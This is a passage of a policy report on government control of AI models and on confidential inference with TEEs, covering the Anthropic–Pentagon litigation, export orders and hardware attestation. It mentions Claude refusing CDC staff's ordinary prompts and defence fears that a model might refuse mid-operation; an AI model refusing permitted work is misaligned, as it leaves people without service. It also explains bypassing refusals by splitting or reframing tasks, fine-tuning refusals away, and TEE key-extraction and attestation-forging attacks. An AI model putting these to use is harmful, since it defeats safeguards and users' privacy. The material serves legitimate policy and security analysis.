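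Early rulings were split. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's and Hegseth's bans and the section 3252 designation, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military AI purchases during a war. Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

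Both cases raised the question of whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Michael had written in March that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, had no technical means of controlling it and had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* reported. By August the government had backed away from Michael's claim. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ends when it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and that it cannot then see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

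On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that a company openly enforcing the terms of a contract was not an "adversary" committing sabotage under section 3252, and that the statute did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company.

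The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Its decision did not depend on the kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas had suggested setting that issue aside at the May hearing, because the Pentagon would still be worried that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He wrote for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic's motive did not matter, because section 4713, unlike section 3252, does not require hostility. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

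Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor whose restrictions it disliked. An analysis in the National Law Review adds two ordinary examples, a software firm that can cut off customers who don't pay and a developer that can send out updates.

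There is limited evidence that Claude might refuse at a bad moment. In 2025 it refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Pentagon can test each model for such refusals before deploying it, which should catch the common ones. Testing is less likely to find a refusal that appears only in an unusual battlefield situation, and a commander might reasonably worry about that.

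The courts also disagreed about free speech, though both relied on the Pentagon's willingness to deal with Anthropic despite its criticism. Katsas took this as evidence that the criticism had not bothered officials, who broke with Anthropic over a contract term. Lin thought it showed that officials could accept Anthropic's position on the contract and were punishing the company for the publicity. Each reading fits the measures before that court. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, announced in a post about Anthropic's "arrogance", went far beyond what a contract dispute required. Section 4713 let the Pentagon remove a supplier with which it could not agree terms, as buyers routinely do.

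On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 18, the government urged the judges to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by the end of the month. While the current ruling stands, a developer may still train a model to refuse to sort through Americans' private messages for an agency, for example. But section 4713 gives developers a reason not to, because the Pentagon can treat that refusal as a defect in the supply chain and make its contractors stop using the model in their work for it.

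### What restrains a model on government machines

When Claude answers a nurse's question, Anthropic runs the computers and can block a request or close an account. Anthropic can't do either on a classified network, so only contracts, law and the model's training restrain what officials do.

Lin called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic would learn that an agency had broken the terms only if an insider told it, and could then sue or decline to supply the next model. This arrangement assures the Pentagon that Anthropic cannot switch off its software, but it also prevents Anthropic from checking whether agencies follow the contract.

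Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a defence software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. He cited this as evidence of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael also described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders offered to grant exceptions to their two bans if the Pentagon called them in real time. The Pentagon took this as a claim to a veto over operations. Even if a contract required such calls, an officer who thought lives were at stake might not make one.

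The only limit in an "all lawful uses" contract is the law. The law forbids a good deal, but the agency's own lawyers usually decide what it means, and few outsiders can check their interpretation on classified programmes. The law also leaves gaps, so a programme that fed Claude records that agencies can buy without a warrant might be lawful and still be the mass surveillance that Anthropic's policy forbade.

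Training is different because it works without anyone from the company present. A model trained to refuse a task will usually refuse it on a classified server too. But the model has no information about the job beyond its prompt, so an analyst can get around the training by describing a file on Americans as a file on foreigners, or by dividing a forbidden job into pieces that each look harmless.

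Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model. They collect a few hundred or a few thousand forbidden requests, write a compliant answer to each, and run a short additional round of training that adjusts the weights until the model gives similar answers. The adjustments are small, so the model keeps most of its other abilities. This retraining costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and the developer gets no signal that it has happened.

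So it matters whether the Pentagon can get the weights of a model it uses. A classified deployment puts a copy on machines that Anthropic does not control, but using the model through an application does not give officials access to its files. When a defence contractor operates the cloud, an official who wanted to retrain Claude would need the contractor's engineers to extract the weights, as well as software to train them. The contractor might refuse, citing its agreement with Anthropic, but it also depends on the Pentagon for business and can receive government orders. Anthropic would probably learn of the retraining only if somebody told it, so on classified machines the trained-in refusals may last only as long as one contractor keeps refusing to extract the weights. A later section covers ways of dividing custody so that no single company can release the weights.

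### Testing before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for early access to their strongest models. The National Security Agency leads work on classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials pushed for 14.

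The order requires no licence and compels nobody to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves a gap if a major developer declines. It also mentions earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to new models before and after release. The order adds a secret threshold and a leading role for intelligence and defence agencies.

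The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the administration's framework in early August and kept it private. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed unknowns including which models it covers and whether a participating company may also share its model with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot confirm whether "access" means an account on the company's servers or a copy of the model to run elsewhere. An account would be enough for most tests of hacking ability, and a later section describes how to test a model without taking the weights.

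Critics, including the Center, argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and OpenAI's experience supports them. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Executive Order 14409 did not require this, but every developer had already seen the government shut down a rival's model in an afternoon.

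### Deciding who else may use a model

That model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public in June as a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Reports soon appeared that users could bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, the order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

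Anthropic had no way to tell citizens from foreigners among its users, so it switched the models off worldwide. On June 26 the department let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had negotiated instead of going to court, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its lost access.

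The legal basis was shaky. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when both people are in California. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether a chatbot account counts as such a release, since the dangerous answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and Commerce has itself said that potential access does not count. A Biden-era rule could have given the department clearer power over the weights themselves through a new control category, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. The weak legal basis hardly mattered in practice, because a company with 90 minutes to comply cannot get a court ruling first.

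Technical measures that hide a user's words do not protect against such an order. A service that cannot read the nurse's question can still refuse to answer it, and the government needs only the refusal. Only models already running on people's own computers would remain available. Anthropic's remedy may also weaken privacy. During the shutdown, the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could obey such an order without cutting off everyone. A company that has to check nationality will find it harder to offer the anonymous access described in the previous section.

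### Taking the weights, or the company

None of these measures is known to have made a developer hand over its weights. Biden's order called for reports about the weights, the Pentagon wanted freedom to use a model it already had, and the Commerce Department wanted to restrict other people's access to one. A government does not need its own copy of the weights for most purposes, but it would want one to retrain the model or to keep running it after a contract ended.

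The president might try to obtain a model's weights under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Anthropic would object that it does not sell its weights, so the order would require something it does not supply. The government could answer that Anthropic already delivers complete models to contractors' servers. No court has settled this question. A separate title of the original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953.

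In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took control of the steel mills to prevent a strike, though no statute authorized it. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back. Returning seized property works much better for mills than for model weights. If agents copied a model's files and a judge later ruled against them, they could return the drives, but nobody could be sure that no copy remained.

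A government that owned an AI company would not need a legal order to obtain or control its models. Nationalising the AI companies, as Ackerman has called for, would give the government the powers of their directors, who can tell staff to hand over weights or drop a safeguard. Congress could do this by statute if it paid the owners. A smaller stake gives less control. When the US government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it did not get a seat on the board. A minority shareholder cannot order engineers to copy weights, though executives may take its requests seriously when it is also their regulator and a large customer.

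The government can pressure a board without owning any shares. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia in November 2026, Trump pressed the directors to bring him back and confirmed that he had called into one of their meetings. *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* (Tom's Hardware, relaying The Washington Post) reports that Hegseth and his deputy considered the Defense Production Act. The Act gives nobody the power to appoint a chief executive, but one person familiar with the discussions said officials could have forced Nvidia to move more of its production to military projects, reducing its profits. The board reinstated Huang on November 23. The same method might work on an AI developer that refused to hand over its weights. An administration could claim so much of the company's computing power for government work that little remained for paying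 customers, then offer to stop in exchange for the weights.

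## How does confidential inference hide prompts from the company that runs the model?

A company that stores no chats cannot hand over old ones, but the nurse's next question still reaches its servers in readable form. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a design document for the servers behind the AI features on its phones, explains why users have had to trust a company's claims about what happens to their questions. Outsiders cannot check whether a service keeps logs, and a software update may start logging by accident. A load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, may record thousands of requests in full while engineers trace a fault. During an outage, administrators can use emergency access that is very hard to restrict.

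Confidential inference removes the company's access to prompts by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The nurse's phone sends her question only to a server that uses a TEE.

### One question, from phone to answer

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, explains how a trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps out the machine's operator. Even the core of the operating system cannot read the TEE's memory, and the usual debugging tools for watching a program run do not work inside it. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which code the TEE is running, a process called remote attestation. Hardware has to enforce these protections because an administrator could get around a software lock by loading more software.

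Attestation depends on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. When the nurse asks her question, this happens:

1. The server starts up. It hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware to the program that runs the model, and the chip records the hashes, known as measurements.
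2. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys. The public key encrypts and anyone may have it. The private key decrypts and never leaves the TEE.
3. The chip signs a document that contains the measurements and the public key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
4. The phone checks the certificate and the signature, then looks for the measurements in a public transparency log. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
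5. The phone encrypts the question so that only the TEE's private key can unlock it. The load balancers and other machines along the way carry text they cannot read.
6. The TEE decrypts the question, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes both.

The last step depends on the software. In an independent analysis, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget what it has read. To guard against mistakes, Apple gives its servers no remote login or general logging tool and lets them send out only a fixed set of performance data. Whenever a server's security chip restarts, it also picks new random keys for the disk and discards the old ones, so any user data left on the disk becomes unreadable.

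### A public list of every version

A dishonest company could write a second version of its software that copies every question to a folder. The chip would measure and sign that version just as accurately as the honest one, so the phone also checks the log.

The log is public, and companies can add to it but not quietly remove anything. Such logs usually hash their entries in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains that depends on every entry. Anyone who saved yesterday's final hash can check that today's log only adds entries to yesterday's. A phone needs about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry is in a log of a million, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

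The log proves that a version exists and that everyone can see its fingerprint, but someone still has to work out what the software does. The best method is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party controls the build, the others cannot be sure that it added nothing. Apple publishes the finished software and some of the source code, but Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot rebuild the software, and that Apple has removed the labels that make compiled code easier to follow.

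Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a software version after adding it to the log, so phones may trust that version for weeks before any outsider has examined it. A company that added a spying feature would eventually have to publish the evidence, which should deter a permanent change more than a brief one.

### Bringing the GPU inside

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. The prompt, the response and the weights all pass between the two, so a TEE that covers only the main processor would leave them exposed.

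Some GPUs, starting with Nvidia's H100, can act as TEEs. The GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it into its own private memory, turns off its debugging features and signs an attestation. In the strictest design, only the GPU has the key, so the main processor passes along data it cannot read. More commonly, the main processor has a TEE too, which decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU. A developer can also attach an ordinary GPU to the main processor's TEE and block the rest of the machine from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because the data travels unencrypted between the main processor and the GPU.

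*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the GPU outside the TEE and disguises the numbers sent to it. Much of a model's work is multiplying a table of numbers E, which represents the user's words, by a table of weights W. A TEE under the user's control adds a random table M and sends E + M to an ordinary GPU, which returns EW + MW. The TEE then subtracts MW to get the true result, EW. It can compute MW without having the weights because it sets M = SP, where S is a fresh secret table and P is a fixed table that the GPU has already multiplied by W, so MW = S(PW).

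In tests, the share of tokens that an attacker could reconstruct from the data on the GPU fell from over 97.5 per cent to an average of 1.34 per cent. But the formula seems to leave a gap, because the GPU has P, which has fewer rows than columns, so there are nonzero vectors v for which Pv = 0. Multiplying the disguised table by one of them removes the disguise, since (E + SP)v = Ev. Each v reveals only one combination of E's columns, but there may be many such vectors. An attacker who used them might reconstruct more tokens than the attackers in the tests did, unless the software does something the formula omits. The design also assumes that the provider follows the protocol, and a provider acting under a government order might not.

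### Locking the weights to approved code

Attestation can protect the weights too. The developer encrypts them and leaves the key with a key management service, a separate system that uses keys on request without revealing them. When a TEE starts, it sends the service its attestation and a new public key. If the measurements match the approved software, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key, so only the TEE can decrypt it. On the classified machines described in the previous section, a contractor's engineers who copied the model's files would then get only encrypted weights.

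Whoever sets the rules of the key service controls decryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud provider, changes one policy and decrypts the weights. An employee following a government order could make the same change. The key service can instead run inside the TEE, so that the key never exists outside it. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights, designed to resist state-backed thieves, effectively require this setup.

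These measures protect the weights only while the model is running. Training normally leaves the developer with an unencrypted copy, so the developer would have to destroy that copy or do the final training inside a TEE too. A later section covers dividing the key among several holders, which addresses the developer's own access.

A service can protect the weights, the prompts, or both. For example, a cloud company can keep a developer's weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) but decrypt each prompt outside it before passing the prompt in. To know whether a "confidential inference" service hides prompts from the company, a customer therefore needs to know where the service decrypts them.

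### Why it is hard to single out one user

Suppose an agency orders Apple to provide every question the nurse asks from now on. Apple's AI servers keep nothing, and its staff cannot read a question while a server is processing it. Agents could try to tamper with one server and steer her questions to it, and Apple designed its service assuming that someone might try this.

Apple's load balancer cannot identify who sent a question, because the phone presents a blind-signed token and sends its request through an outside relay, as in the scheme for anonymous questions described earlier. The load balancer offers the phone a small group of servers, and the phone encrypts the question so that only those servers can read it. To use the nurse's network address to direct her question to particular servers, agents would need to control both the relay and the load balancer.

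Suppose agents secretly controlled 10 of 10,000 servers but could not steer the nurse's questions to them. If each question went to a random server, they would see one in a thousand on average. If she asked 1,000 questions in a year, they would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. They would also see a thousandth of everyone else's questions, with no names attached, and would have to recognise hers from their content. To be sure of reading all her questions, they would have to control every server.

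If the company altered the software on every server, the new version would appear in the log. A later section considers whether a government could order a company to do this anyway, or to change the checking software on the user's phone.

However, if a server gave the nurse a different public key from everyone else, it could recognise every message encrypted with that key as hers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit of Meta's equivalent system by the security firm Trail of Bits, listed two medium-severity flaws that might have let someone identify users by changing keys. It also noted that an attacker could target users by region.

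Apple's tokens have a weakness too. Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on Macs and an iPhone and found that each single-use token contains a number linking it to a longer-lived token on the same device. Someone with both tokens and that number could tell which questions came from the same device, but not whose device it was. Apple limits the risk by giving all three only to the server that answers the question.

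The team also found that the service differed from Apple's documents. According to the documents, the service checks that the two tokens belong together, but requests still worked when the team swapped tokens between two Macs. "Single-use" tokens worked up to five times, and Apple's servers did not verify the signature on the longer-lived token, although the published source code included that step. None of this exposed the content of anyone's requests, but it shows that a running service can differ from its published description in ways that only outside testing finds.

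### What outsiders can check at Apple, Google and Meta

Apple gives outsiders the most to examine. It provides the software for every version and tools that simulate one of its servers on a Mac. Researchers have found problems, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one researcher earned $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices follow the published protocol and found that answers did not depend on earlier questions, which is consistent with the servers not retaining data. However, the device automatically determines when to use the cloud, and no setting keeps all processing local. For example, summarising a message in Apple's Mail app sends its text to Apple's servers.

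Apple originally ran the service only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it added Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, and by November its most capable cloud model ran there, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Google now physically controls some of the servers, but iPhones accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two more protections: a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service, and attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American companies, so using independent vendors protects less against the US government than against a thief.

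When Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, it offered much less for outsiders to check. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that servers prove themselves to an internal Google system, which gives approved servers a secret key. The phone trusts any server with that key. Google publishes the hashes of its server programs, but it was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation. For now, customers rely largely on Google and on NCC Group (2025), a security firm that spent 100 person-days on a review for Google. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based computing platform that isolates part of the service.

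Meta's Private Processing is closer to Apple's design. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, a separate company, Fastly, relays the requests, and the phone checks the server's measurements against a log run by another outside company, currently Cloudflare. Meta therefore cannot rewrite the log by itself. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in the system, eight of them severe, and explains how Meta fixed notable ones. In one severe case, the attestation included no proof that it was recent, so an old attestation could pass for a new one.

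| System | Hardware | What outsiders can check | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centres | Apple chips | Public log, every version's software, some source code | Apple Intelligence features such as Mail summaries |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs | Public log and software; Apple promised researchers access to live servers | Apple's most capable cloud model |
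| Google Private AI Compute (at launch) | AMD processors, Google's own AI chips | Hashes of server programs, public summary of a review | Suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs | Log run by Cloudflare, list of audit findings | WhatsApp AI features, Incognito Chat, AI glasses |

Meta's record shows that a company can withdraw this kind of protection. It removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages, citing low use, five days before it launched Incognito Chat in May 2026, which lets people talk to its chatbot through Private Processing (Tech Times, *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption*, 2026). Meta has since extended Private Processing to its AI glasses, including data it stores for them (Pogorelec, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, 2026).

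If a colleague asks WhatsApp to summarise a strike group's chat, the nurse's messages also go to Meta's servers. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises a setting that keeps sensitive chats out of AI features. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski argue that the technology does not resolve the conflict between secure messaging and AI (*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, 2026). Ordinary end-to-end encryption requires the nurse to trust only the people in the conversation, but a summary also requires her to trust a chip maker and whoever checks Meta's code.

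Regulation can keep these services out of a country. Siri AI, the Apple assistant that uses Private Cloud Compute, did not launch in the EU or China, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Apple said it was working through regulatory requirements in China.

### Do ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way?

As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to use confidential inference by default. Dittmar and colleagues note that all three store users' chats, and the disclosures to police described earlier would have been impossible if OpenAI and Anthropic could not read them. OpenAI has planned client-side encryption but not launched it. Anthropic helped write the design paper, but its 30-day retention rule depends on staff being able to read flagged chats. Google has a working system but launched it for particular Pixel phone features, not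 for the Gemini chatbot as a whole.

Temporary or incognito modes are no substitute for confidential inference. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), Meta says that other companies offering such modes can still see the questions and answers as they pass through. This is advertising, but it is accurate about ordinary servers. Meta's own protection applies only when a user starts an Incognito Chat.

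A business can build its own confidential inference service. Google Cloud rents out confidential GPUs and has released free software that encrypts a prompt on the customer's device and keeps it encrypted until it reaches the TEE (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). Customers of one Google Cloud service can also have Intel, rather than Google, check the attestation. The nurse's hospital could run an open-weight model this way and keep Google from reading her question.

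### What it costs

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured how much TEEs slow a model down. They ran the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on Intel servers using two kinds of TEE. SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer). TDX is easier to set up but requires trusting the operating system inside the virtual machine. The researchers also ran the 7 billion parameter version on an Nvidia H100 GPU rented from Microsoft's cloud, with and without the GPU's confidential mode.

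| Setup | Loss of speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| One Intel processor, SGX | 4.8–6.2% |
| One Intel processor, TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two Intel processors, TDX | 12.1–23.8% |
| One Nvidia H100 GPU | 4.4–7.5% |

The GPU's speed loss shrank as it handled longer prompts and more of them at once. Most of the extra work comes from starting each calculation and moving data in and out, which takes a smaller share of the time when the calculation is larger. A provider that lost 4.4 to 7.5 per cent of its speed would need about 5 to 8 per cent more GPU time to produce the same output.

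The study also compared the price of a million tokens on a confidential GPU and on protected Intel processors, using Google's discounted spot prices for the Intel machines. The GPU cost up to twice as much with short prompts and few users, but the costs were equal with 128 requests at a time. Intel processors may therefore suit a small clinic, while a busy chatbot would do better with GPUs.

These figures probably understate the overhead for the largest models. A single H100 can hold a model of only about 30 billion parameters, and frontier models need many GPUs working together. The H100 does not encrypt its main memory or its direct link to other GPUs, so secure traffic must go through the main processor. Chrapek and colleagues cited a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between machines, compared with 40 without protection. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, fixes both security gaps, but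 they expected the additional encryption to slow it down. Apple now uses Blackwell GPUs on Google Cloud, so the overhead is evidently acceptable to a company of its size.

Confidential inference has drawbacks besides slower speed. Engineers cannot log in to see why a server is failing. The company cannot train on chats it never sees, and it has the same trouble spotting misuse as a company that keeps no chats. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey quoted in Tech Times, worries that nobody can investigate harmful advice once the conversation no longer exists.

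### What stays visible

Confidential inference hides the words of a conversation, but other people can still learn a good deal about it.

- **Account.** Apple's identity service knows which users and devices it has given tokens to. An investigator could learn that the nurse is able to use the service, though not what she has asked.
- **Timing.** An agency with logs from both the relay and Apple could still try to match her to a question by the time she sent it, which would be easier at four in the morning than at midday.
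- **Length.** Encryption does not hide how long a message is unless the software pads it. A long upload followed by a short reply looks like a request for a summary. If an answer arrives word by word without padding, an eavesdropper may learn the length of each word.
- **Web searches.** In Incognito Chat, Meta's model can run up to five searches for each prompt, with at most 100 characters in each. The searches leave the TEE and pass through Meta's systems to an outside search company. Meta removes the user's identity, but 100 characters are enough to name a hospital and a strike.
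- **Safety alerts.** A filter inside the TEE can refuse a request without telling anyone. If it sends text to human reviewers, they can read it and so can anyone with legal power over them.

The rules for safety alerts deserve the most attention because a government could press a company to broaden them. The filter is part of the measured software, so any change to it appears in the log. Many filters are AI models, though, and an outsider comparing two sets of weights could see that they differed but not that the new version also flagged talk of strikes. A filter that reports only a category and a severity, like OpenAI's system for business customers, would reveal much less.

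The TEE also doesn't protect copies on the user's side. An iPhone can export a list of the requests it has sent to Private Cloud Compute, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*. Police with an unlocked phone could therefore export it too. The Siri app also keeps old conversations and syncs them between devices through iCloud. If Apple holds a key to the iCloud copies, it could be made to hand over conversations that its AI servers have already deleted.

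## Does confidential inference hold if the state can reach the server or the chip maker?

Confidential inference stops a company's administrators from reading the nurse's question while a server answers it. But government agents can enter a data centre with a warrant and open the machines, order the owner's technicians to do it, or put pressure on the company that made the processors. Google, Meta and part of Apple's service rely on Intel or AMD processors, and neither maker designed its trusted execution environments (TEEs) to withstand these actions.

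### What the makers promise and what they leave out

AMD's SEV-SNP, like Intel's TDX, protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among many customers. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD promises that the hypervisor cannot read the virtual machine's memory or secretly alter it, and that the virtual machine can prove to a remote user which code it started with. AMD does not promise that the service will keep running, because whoever controls the power can shut down the server.

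The customer still has to trust AMD, and to trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to tamper with it. In a cloud, the same company usually hosts the machine and operates the hypervisor. A Google Cloud customer therefore distrusts Google's software but relies on Google's technicians not to attach anything to the circuit board. A government order can apply to the company in both roles.

Intel (2026) promises that its memory protection stops software attacks from reading data, altering it or replaying an old copy. Against physical attacks, it promises only partial protection from reading and none from replay. "Partial" means that the encryption works against someone who sees the scrambled data once, for instance after pulling the memory out of a machine, but not against someone who watches it change.

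Other descriptions claim broader protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* lists physical attacks among the things TDX protects against, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of a TEE, quoted earlier, includes people with physical access among the outsiders a TEE should keep out. The journalist Dan Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about TEEs (*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, 2025). The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these systems are meant for (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). Intel had published its exclusion in 2021, so it broke no written promise, but many customers had evidently not understood it.

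### Why encrypted memory leaks

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into slots beside the processor. The processor encrypts the data it sends to them in 16-byte blocks, using each block's address as an input. This encryption is deterministic, which means that writing the same 16 bytes to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result.

Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to the same address. Someone watching the wires cannot decrypt either word but will see the same two patterns recur. If they learn the answer once, they can work out all the others.

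Watching a program's encrypted memory reads is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a message with hash h, a chip with private key d picks a one-time secret k, computes a number r from it, and publishes r together with s = (h + rd)/k, where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can compute d = (sk − h)/r. While computing r, the signing program uses k a few bits at a time to choose entries from a small table in memory. Each entry has the same encrypted form every time the program reads it, so an attacker watching the reads can tell which entry the program chose and work out those bits of k.

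Intel's early TEEs for desktop computers prevented this by varying the encryption with every write. They protected only a few hundred megabytes, whereas a server may need to protect a terabyte, and fresh randomness for every write takes extra storage and time. Intel and AMD both chose deterministic encryption for servers.

### Four attacks

In autumn 2025, two teams published three attacks that exploit this weakness. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A fourth attack, from 2026, needs no equipment.

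| Attack | What it worked on | Access and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel servers with older DDR4 memory | Physical access; under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access; low-cost custom interposer | Reading and changing protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel and AMD servers with current DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Stolen Intel attestation key; secrets from an AMD TEE; false pass on Nvidia's attestation |
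| Milan root secret (May 2026) | AMD's Milan processors | Administrator's control of the server and its firmware | Forged attestations for any firmware version |

Earlier work had put the cost of spying on memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it in *TEE.fail* with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. They recovered an Intel attestation key from one signing operation on a machine with every current security update. They also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server chips, whose newest defence hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone monitoring the memory bus.

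One version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. Goodin puts the time needed on site at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts it at about 15. The attacker can remove the equipment after extracting the key. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which a data centre's owner already has, so an owner acting under a government order would find it easier than a burglar would.

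The researchers tested copies of real services, including Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all share a master key. They extracted a private key from a single machine's TEE and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's data.

### What a forged attestation gives away

Before the nurse's phone sends a question, it checks that a genuine chip signed the server's attestation and that the software's fingerprint appears in a public log. An agency with a stolen attestation key can set up an ordinary server and sign a false attestation that the server runs the approved software in a TEE. The phone accepts it because the signature and certificate are valid and the approved software's fingerprint is in the log. The phone then encrypts the question so that the agency's server can read it. The agency can pass the question to a real server and return its answer, so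 the nurse notices nothing.

Nvidia's GPUs produce their own attestations, but these do not identify the virtual machine that is using the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a valid attestation from somebody else's GPU as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI software with no protection.

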